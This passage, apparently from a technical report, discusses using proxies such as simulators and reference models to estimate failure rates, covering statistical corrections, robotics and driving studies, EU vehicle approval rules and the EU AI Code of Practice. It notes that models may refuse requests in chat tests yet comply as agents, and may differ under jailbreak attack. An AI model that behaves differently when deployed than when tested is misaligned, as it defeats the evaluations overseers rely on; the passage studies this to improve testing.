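| Combined, $k = 1$ | 3.0% | 1.7 points |
| Combined, $k = 0.35$ | 3.3% | 1.1 points |

The proxy's own rate is the most precise figure in the table, but it is more than twice the target's measured rate, and more proxy runs would increase its precision without correcting that error. The combined estimate with $k = 1$ is worse than ignoring the proxy because it treats every proxy failure as a target failure. In the sample, 11 of the 17 proxy failures were false alarms, and their randomness adds noise to the estimate.

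The best value of $k$ is the amount by which a proxy failure raises the chance of a target failure. For results that are either pass or fail, this is

$$k \approx t - m = \frac{6}{17} - \frac{1}{183} \approx 0.35,$$

where $t$ is the transfer rate and $m$ is the share of proxy passes that fail on the target. With this value, the combined estimate equals $t\,\bar P_N + m\,(1 - \bar P_N)$, the general formula for a target's failure rate. Setting $k$ to 1 beats the target-only estimate only if $t - m$ is more than about one half. A tester who hasn't measured either rate shouldn't assume that it is.

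Even with the best $k$, the gain is modest. Reaching a standard error of 1.1 points from the target alone would take about 275 target runs, so the 10,000 proxy runs replaced about 75. At the Concord team's pace, that saves three half-days on the track. Just 2,000 proxy runs would have replaced about 68 target runs, and an unlimited number only about 77. The gain is limited by how closely the proxy's results follow the target's, which more proxy runs don't change.

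The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same 200 target runs by using the proxy results to choose them. A random sample of 200 contains only about 16 tests that the proxy fails, yet much of the uncertainty is about how the target behaves on those tests. With $t$ and $m$ as in the example, the best choice is about 72 tests that the proxy failed and 128 that it passed, each picked at random from its group. The tester then weights the two groups by their shares of the 10,000 proxy tests. This lowers the standard error to about 0.8 points, which would otherwise take almost 600 random target runs.

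These figures rest on very few failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the transfer rate runs from about 14 to 62 per cent, so the best $k$ is uncertain too. The one missed failure adds half a percentage point to the combined estimate of 3.3 per cent, and a second would have added the same. Choosing $k$ from the same pairs also introduces a small bias, which the tester can avoid by fixing $k$ from earlier tests.

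The method also depends on how the tester picked the tests. If a search produced the 10,000 proxy tests and a random draw produced the 200 pairs, the bracket compares two different kinds of test and the correction is meaningless. If a search produced both, the estimate applies only to the kind of test the search finds.

### Uses in robotics and driving

Robotics researchers have the same shortage of real runs, because someone has to set up each trial by hand. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method for estimating how well a robot's control program performs in the real world. The researchers simulate each real trial with the same robot, objects, starting positions, background and lighting, then add many more simulated trials. They combine the results through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small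 set of real measurements and many machine-made predictions. The basic form of this method is the combined estimate with $k = 1$. The real trials correct the simulator's average error, so the estimate can be sound even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator saves few real trials.

The savings can be much larger when the simulator follows reality closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) used an internal simulator that rebuilds recorded drives with neural networks, and ran the same driving software on the road and in simulation. It had 138 paired recordings of events at intersections and 75 of drives on curvy roads. For the nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real samples alone, nearly six times as many. With unlimited simulation, a correlation that high would make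 the 138 pairs worth roughly a hundred times as many real samples, so the amount of simulation presumably limited the gain.

This result is encouraging for estimating an average distance, but it doesn't establish the same saving for a collision rate. A distance carries more information than a pass or a fail, and simulated and real distances can agree closely in ordinary traffic even if the simulator gets rare near-collisions wrong. The simulator also reconstructed drives that had already happened, and its correlation with reality may be lower for scenes that no car has recorded, where testers most need it.

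*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) addresses the risk of choosing the wrong proxy. The method tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and corrects for this afterwards. It uses simple models of how an automated vehicle might behave to guess which scenarios are dangerous. According to the paper, relying on one such model is very risky because the vehicle under test may behave too differently for the estimate to be efficient. The method therefore combines several models using control variates, the statistical family that includes the combined estimate. Regression gives each model its own weight, in effect a separate $k$ for each proxy. These weights are hard to estimate when a scenario has many dimensions.

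A chatbot developer could use the same approach during a limited release by adding a small sample of real conversations to a much larger number from deployment simulation. This would help only with common failures. OpenAI measured 15.9 cases per 100,000 replies for help with violent crime, and at that rate a developer would need about 44,000 real replies to expect even seven failures. If there are no failures among the pairs, the measured transfer rate and the best estimate of $k$ are both zero, however many conversations the developer simulates.

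### Simulation in European vehicle approval

In the European Union, the driving system of a fully automated vehicle needs type-approval, an official certificate that the design meets the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions and lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, and left the part on simulation unchanged.

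A manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible in five respects: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its models and code are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its driving conditions. The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use the simulation as evidence.

Several of the detailed requirements bear directly on the premises. The manufacturer must explore the simulator's settings widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, which applies falsification to the simulator instead of the car. It must also identify the parameters that affect the results most, measure how much random models vary, and be able to replay their runs exactly. Finally, it must estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add suitable safety margins.

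The regulation doesn't set a figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, and must justify them for the purpose of the test. One number for every purpose would make little sense, but this arrangement lets manufacturers propose their own pass mark. The approval authority must assess the documents but can choose whether to run physical tests of the simulation.

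Manufacturers also don't have to report how many simulated failures recur on a real car, or how many simulated passes fail there. They can validate the sensor models, the vehicle model, the integrated system or some combination of these. Checking the parts separately could have been misleading for the small model car, because its inaccurate simulated motion changed no result, while its clean sensor data hid real failures. Comparing whole simulated runs with matching real ones would have revealed the problem, and regulators could reasonably require this.

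The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation will perform the same way in scenarios outside that set. A finite number of comparisons can make this more plausible but can't guarantee it.

Besides simulation, the regulation sets out tests with dummy targets, such as a pedestrian dummy that crosses the lane at 5 kilometres an hour. After approval, the manufacturer has to report to the authority every year and show that the vehicle's performance in use is consistent with the safety assessed before its release. Because these reports cover the deployed vehicle itself, an authority could use them to check the predictions the manufacturer based on simulation.

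### Evaluations under the EU's AI code

The rules for language models are newer and less specific about proxies. Independent experts wrote *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, among others, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*) applies to providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers.

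The chapter covers models, not the products that companies build with them. But signatories recognise that they should also consider the software around a model, as far as they can foresee it, because it can affect how well the safeguards work. The chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can be used as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use. Unlike a car manufacturer, the provider doesn't have to compare test results with results from the deployed system.

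The table compares the two texts with the five premises. Some entries for the code are only examples of how a provider may show that its results are sound.

| Premise | Vehicle manufacturers, for simulation | Signatories of the AI code |
|---|---|---|
| The failure repeats and the judge was right | Measure the variation in random models, and be able to replay runs | Examples: repeat evaluations, inspect outputs, check agreement between human judges |
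| The cause lies in a shared part | Search for unrealistic behaviour, and find the most influential parameters | Example: vary individual parts of an evaluation |
| The input can reach that part | Validate on scenarios that cover as many driving conditions as possible | Match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model |
| No other layer stops the failure | No specific requirement | Test safeguards under attack, and compare risks with and without them |
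| No layer changes the behaviour | Compare simulated and real results, for parts or for the whole | Match the expected scaffold or tools |

The code has stronger requirements than the vehicle rules for the layers around a model. Providers have to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards and report how the risk changes when the safeguards are on. If the tests use the same inputs, the results provide both factors of the filter calculation. Providers also have to match the tools and scaffolds of planned products and of known existing products built on similar models. This reduces the risk that a model refuses a request in chat tests but carries it out when deployed as an agent. The tests can't cover a system prompt that a customer writes afterward.

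Signatories also have to allow a safety margin for errors in their assessments, and the code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. Providers would have to guess at this margin unless they compared their forecasts with what happened after release, as OpenAI did with deployment simulation.

The code also lets a provider do less testing on a new model when a reference model has passed. The provider may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, and skip the independent external evaluation otherwise required for that risk, if three conditions hold. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. Finally,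 the provider must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

The reference model in effect becomes a proxy for the new one. This is reasonable for risks that depend on ability, such as helping to design a weapon. A model that knows less chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to give more dangerous advice about it, unless the benchmarks fail to bring out what it knows. The inference is weaker for risks that depend on how a model behaves or how easily someone can overcome its refusals. Meade and colleagues found that models with almost the same refusal rates on plain requests could differ greatly under attack, and Pandey and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could make a model easier to attack. Benchmarks of ability wouldn't reveal either difference, so a provider would have to look for them separately.

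The reference model must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, so it may not have been fully assessed. In both cases, the provider must have enough information about the model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for older models probably matters little for the most advanced systems, which are now far more capable than those models, but it could cover smaller models that never went through the full assessment.

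A provider could easily test the inference, because it usually controls both models. It could take the reference model's recorded failures and a random sample of its passes, run the same inputs on the new model, and attack both models with the same effort. If the new model failed many inputs that the reference model had passed, the provider would have good reason to call in the external evaluators after all.
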